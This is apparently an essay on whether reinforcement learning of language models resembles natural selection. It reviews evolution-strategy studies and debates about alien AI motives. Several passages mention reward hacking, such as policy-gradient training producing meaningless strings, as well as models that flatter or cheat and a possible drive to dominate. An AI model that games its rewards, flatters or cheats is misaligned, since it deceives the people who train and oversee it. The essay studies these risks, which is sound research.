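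*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to all the weights of models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each update needed only 30 copies, whereas earlier researchers used 10,000 or more for models a thousand times smaller. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 31.2% to 66.8%. The best policy-gradient run reached 55.1%.

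That advantage may be largely due to a weak policy-gradient baseline. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qiu and colleagues reported 37.3% with the evolution strategy and at most 14.8% with policy gradients. With the same model and puzzle, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, got 53.0% with the evolution strategy and 56.4% with policy gradients. Random mutation seems roughly as good as policy gradients on tasks like these, which is still surprising.

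The two methods change a model very differently. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on four tasks in turn, starting with Countdown. They measured how far the weights had moved as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

| Measurement | Evolution strategy | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown accuracy after training only on it (20.5% before) | 75.1% | 74.5% |
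| Distance moved after Countdown | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| Distance moved after all four tasks | 173.00 | 1.84 |
| Weights that hardly changed after all four tasks | 2.1% | 87.7% |
| General knowledge test after all four tasks (77.5% before) | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| Instruction-following test after all four tasks (79.7% before) | 81.9% | 78.4% |

Nearly all of the evolution strategy's movement was random. Hoy and colleagues show that in directions with no bearing on the task, the method performs a random walk, whose expected distance after T updates of d weights is α√(dT/N). With their settings (α = 0.00075, N = 30, 100 updates per task) and four billion weights, the expected distance is 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth. The measured distances almost exactly match those expected if the scores had no effect. The movement through which the model learned Countdown is too small to show up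 in the total.

Researchers disagree about whether such drift does damage. In the experiments by Abdi and colleagues, the evolution strategy moved the weights about a thousand times as far as the policy gradient, and the model's score on an older skill kept falling after its Countdown score had stopped improving, eventually dropping by about 10%. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that a sparse set of the larger weight changes produced the gains and that most of the rest had little effect. With suitable settings, their models largely kept their other abilities, and they attribute the earlier forgetting to overfitting on small training sets.

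They also found that random mutation has an advantage over policy gradients, which tend to concentrate a model on a few ways of succeeding. In 15 of 18 comparisons, models trained by policy gradient on school maths problems were less likely than the original models to find a correct answer within 16 or 32 attempts. The evolution strategy, with the same number of FLOPs, raised the average likelihood for both 16 and 32 attempts.

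Two methods can use similar compute, learn from similarly sparse scores and reach similar accuracy, even though one moves the weights 100 or 1,000 times as far as the other. Neither compute share nor information share reflects that difference. If undirected variation were the reason evolved creatures have such odd motives, neither measure would account for it.

There is little evidence on whether evolution-like training makes models more likely to cheat, and the evidence that exists suggests the opposite. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for short answers, using both policy-gradient training and an evolution strategy. With little or no penalty on KL divergence, policy-gradient training sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. The evolution strategy never did, even without the penalty. They suggest that it favours solutions that still score well when the model's parameters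 change slightly, which cheating solutions rarely do. The experiment covered only one task and one easily spotted form of cheating, so it is weak evidence that evolution-like training is safer, but it is a reason not to assume that such training is less safe.

Evolution strategies may also be used to train traits closer to character. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses an evolution strategy to improve a model's knowledge of what it knows. This requires comparing the model's answer to a question with its answer to a separate question about whether it knows the answer, and ordinary gradient methods can't compute a gradient across the two.

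### Why blind search works after pretraining

Random mutation succeeds here because pretraining has already produced most of the model's ability. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) dropped even the repeated updates. They made thousands of randomly changed copies of a pretrained model, tested each copy once, kept the best 50 and had them vote on answers. With equal training compute, this mostly matched or beat policy gradients and evolution strategies on models of up to 8 billion parameters. However, the vote requires running 50 models, and part of the gain came from better formatting. Choosing 50 models out of 5,000 takes only about 400 bits.

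Larger pretrained models had a larger share of random neighbours that did better than them on a given task. Most of these neighbours improved on one task and got worse at others. An untrained model had practically no better neighbours, and Gan and Isola compare searching for one to looking for a needle in a haystack.

The effect also appeared in a tiny network that learned to continue curves. Without pretraining, small random changes to its weights made almost no difference to its output. After pretraining on waves, lines and other shapes, random changes produced many different continuations, some of which fitted a new straight line well. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect and random changes couldn't help. Variety in the pretraining data seems to make useful variation easy to find.

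*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar search with 300 random changes per model. The search found versions that were better at school maths in 12 of 18 models, but it found no better versions in any model for the three behaviours that required the most precise changes.

This supports the information argument in one respect. Even the most evolution-like training draws on what pretraining put within reach, whereas natural selection had no human text to start from. What lies within reach isn't necessarily benign, though. Small changes to a pretrained model could produce one that flatters or cheats, or one that is good at mathematics, and the scores determine which of these training finds.

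### Which positions depend on the shares

A low information share would do little to reassure Yudkowsky and Soares. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that predicting human text doesn't give a model human motives, just as a person can predict what drunk people will say without drinking. If so, it hardly matters that most of the bits come from human text. Their case doesn't depend on a rising compute share either, because they hold that gradient descent, like natural selection, blindly adjusts inner parts until the outward behaviour is right.

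They take evolution to show that the outcome of such a process is hard to predict, and a different ratio of RL to pretraining doesn't change that. They don't expect AI to repeat human evolution. In their view, rerunning evolution from the level of jellyfish would almost certainly not produce human values again, and using a different method makes a match even less likely. Most evolved animals don't share human values anyway. Lions, for example, routinely kill other lions' cubs.

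Doomimir, the pessimist in *The Standard Analogy*, argues similarly. He grants that gradient descent and natural selection differ but thinks the differences don't affect the lesson he draws, because human evolution is the only known case of an outer optimisation process producing a general intelligence inside it. He asks what program the updates are building, and Simplicia can only answer that people are working on it. A good answer would come from examining models, not from measuring compute share or information share.

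Simplicia's position depends on information share, because she is reassured by the thought that most of the bits of search come from pretraining. She should be less reassured, since a few bits can select a character. Doomimir's retort that developers went on to apply RL is the part of the debate that depends most on compute share. The retort seemed minor when RL was a finishing step and seems more important now, though compute share alone can't show that it is.

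Pope bases his objection on the structure of evolution, which *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* describes as two processes, one inside the other. Each animal learns a great deal during its life but loses nearly all of it at death, and selection then slightly changes the genes. Humans keep some of this learning by passing it on through culture. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns gets passed on, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as the genome. That explains why human abilities suddenly outpaced evolution, and he sees no comparable waste of learning in AI training.

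The same structure affects motives. Each human brain starts afresh and learns from its own surroundings, so Pope regards ancestral and modern people as the results of different training runs, not as one brain trained in the savannah and then put to use in a city full of sweets. For the analogy to hold, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective left out human values, give it about a billion times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He compares this to using landmines as hubcaps. More ordinary RL meets none of these conditions, so neither share would change his view by itself.

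Some writers put the boundary between evolution and learning elsewhere. CuriousApe11 asked in *natural selection vs gradient descent* why people compare natural selection to gradient descent when they optimise different things. One reply was that, for the design of minds, evolution resembles tuning a learning procedure's settings, while learning from the senses resembles training itself. This matches Pope's mapping. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, prefers to treat all of training as evolution, partly because neural networks have separate phases of training and use, and people don't seem to. On this view, pretraining is as evolutionary as RL, so moving compute from one to the other doesn't make training any more or less like evolution.

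Another group would compare training to selective breeding instead of natural selection. A breeder chooses which dogs to mate and which traits to breed for, much as a developer chooses the tasks and the scoring. Dogs are a fairly encouraging case, since people bred them partly to get along with people, and most do. Gradient descent should work better still, because it doesn't depend on useful mutations arising by chance and because language models already have concepts such as honesty, which dog genomes don't contain.

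Breeding also produces traits that breeders didn't select for. Selection for flat faces produced dogs that struggle to breathe, much as a correct reward for arithmetic taught a model to believe whatever it was told. A friendly dog with superhuman intelligence might also want things that people wouldn't. Still, the breeding version of the analogy directs attention to what the developer rewards. *The Selfish Machine* mentions natural selection as a natural explanation of why an alien intelligence might want to dominate others. A model bred on programming tasks would acquire such a drive only if something like it helped with the tasks or arose by accident.

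For someone who thinks of training as breeding, a larger compute share can mean more breeding, and whether this is good or bad depends on the scoring. A low information share means the breeder has only coarse control. Both measures matter on this view, but less than what earns a reward.

A last group would give up the analogy. They point out that evolution has no fixed goal, since it favours pale moths in clean woods and dark ones among soot, and that most people still want children. Evolution may have been a reasonable guide before there were capable AI systems to study, but experiments on real models now provide much better evidence. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* tries to show that the analogy is still useful by listing facts it fits, such as attackers usually winning arms races over inputs designed to fool a model. But these facts were already known, and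 correct predictions of new ones would be stronger support for the analogy.

These critics find the two shares useful mainly for designing experiments. They give more weight to the insecure-code and reward-hacking studies than to either share, because those studies tested the effect of changing a training condition.

### What to expect as RL grows

If developers move from short problems to projects that take a million tokens each, RL's compute share rises while its information share stays the same or falls. Models should then become more like evolved creatures if compute share is the right measure of RL's influence, but their motives should change little if information share is.

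The mechanism suggests that accidental habits could become a bigger problem as episodes get longer. Suppose that four of eight attempts succeed and that some irrelevant habit also appears in exactly four. The chance that those are the four successful attempts is 1 in 70. If an episode has room for ten such habits, a perfect match is unlikely, but with room for 1,000, about 14 would be expected to match. Other groups of attempts would favour other habits, so most of these accidents should cancel out over many groups. But with longer episodes, a developer can run fewer groups on the same compute, so fewer accidents would cancel out.

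Long episodes also weaken Pope's objection a little. A model can learn a lot from its own notes and mistakes during a million tokens of work, and most of this disappears when the episode ends, so a long episode looks more like an animal's life than a short maths problem does. But a million tokens is only about a thousandth of Pope's 1.2 billion updates per generation, and the policy gradient reinforces what the model wrote during the episode, whereas natural selection can't copy an animal's memories into its genes. The compute ratio is also the reverse of what his conditions require, since learning from an episode takes about three times as many FLOPs as generating it.

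By contrast, if a judge marks every step or writes a critique, the information share rises while the compute share may hardly change. On the information argument, RL then has more influence over the model, but it also looks less like natural selection because the feedback shows what went wrong. Accidental habits should become rarer. Yudkowsky and Soares would still doubt that a model which satisfies a detailed judge shares the judge's aims. On the breeding view, the outcome would depend on how good the judge is.

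The two measures agree only when a model is trained by RL from scratch, without pretraining, because both shares are then 100%. The disanalogy with the genome would also largely disappear, since training on the scores would build the learner. Such a system would therefore fit the evolution analogy better than any language model does. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast for machines that learn from experience instead of imitating people. Gan and Isola's results suggest that training such a system for general tasks would be very slow, though game-playing programs have learned from scratch where self-play kept the scores informative.

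The two arguments make different predictions about language models trained by the method in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025). Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on ordinary text using only random mutation and scoring, with up to 1,048,576 mutants per update, each scored on how well it predicted the text. The model reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte, against 3.58 for a different type of network trained by gradient descent. Ord's three bits per token would be roughly 0.75 bits per byte, so both models were far too weak to have a character worth studying. If the method ever produces a capable model, anyone who thinks selection itself causes alien motives should expect it to be stranger than a model trained on the same text by gradient descent, while anyone who thinks motives come from the text should expect the two to be much alike.
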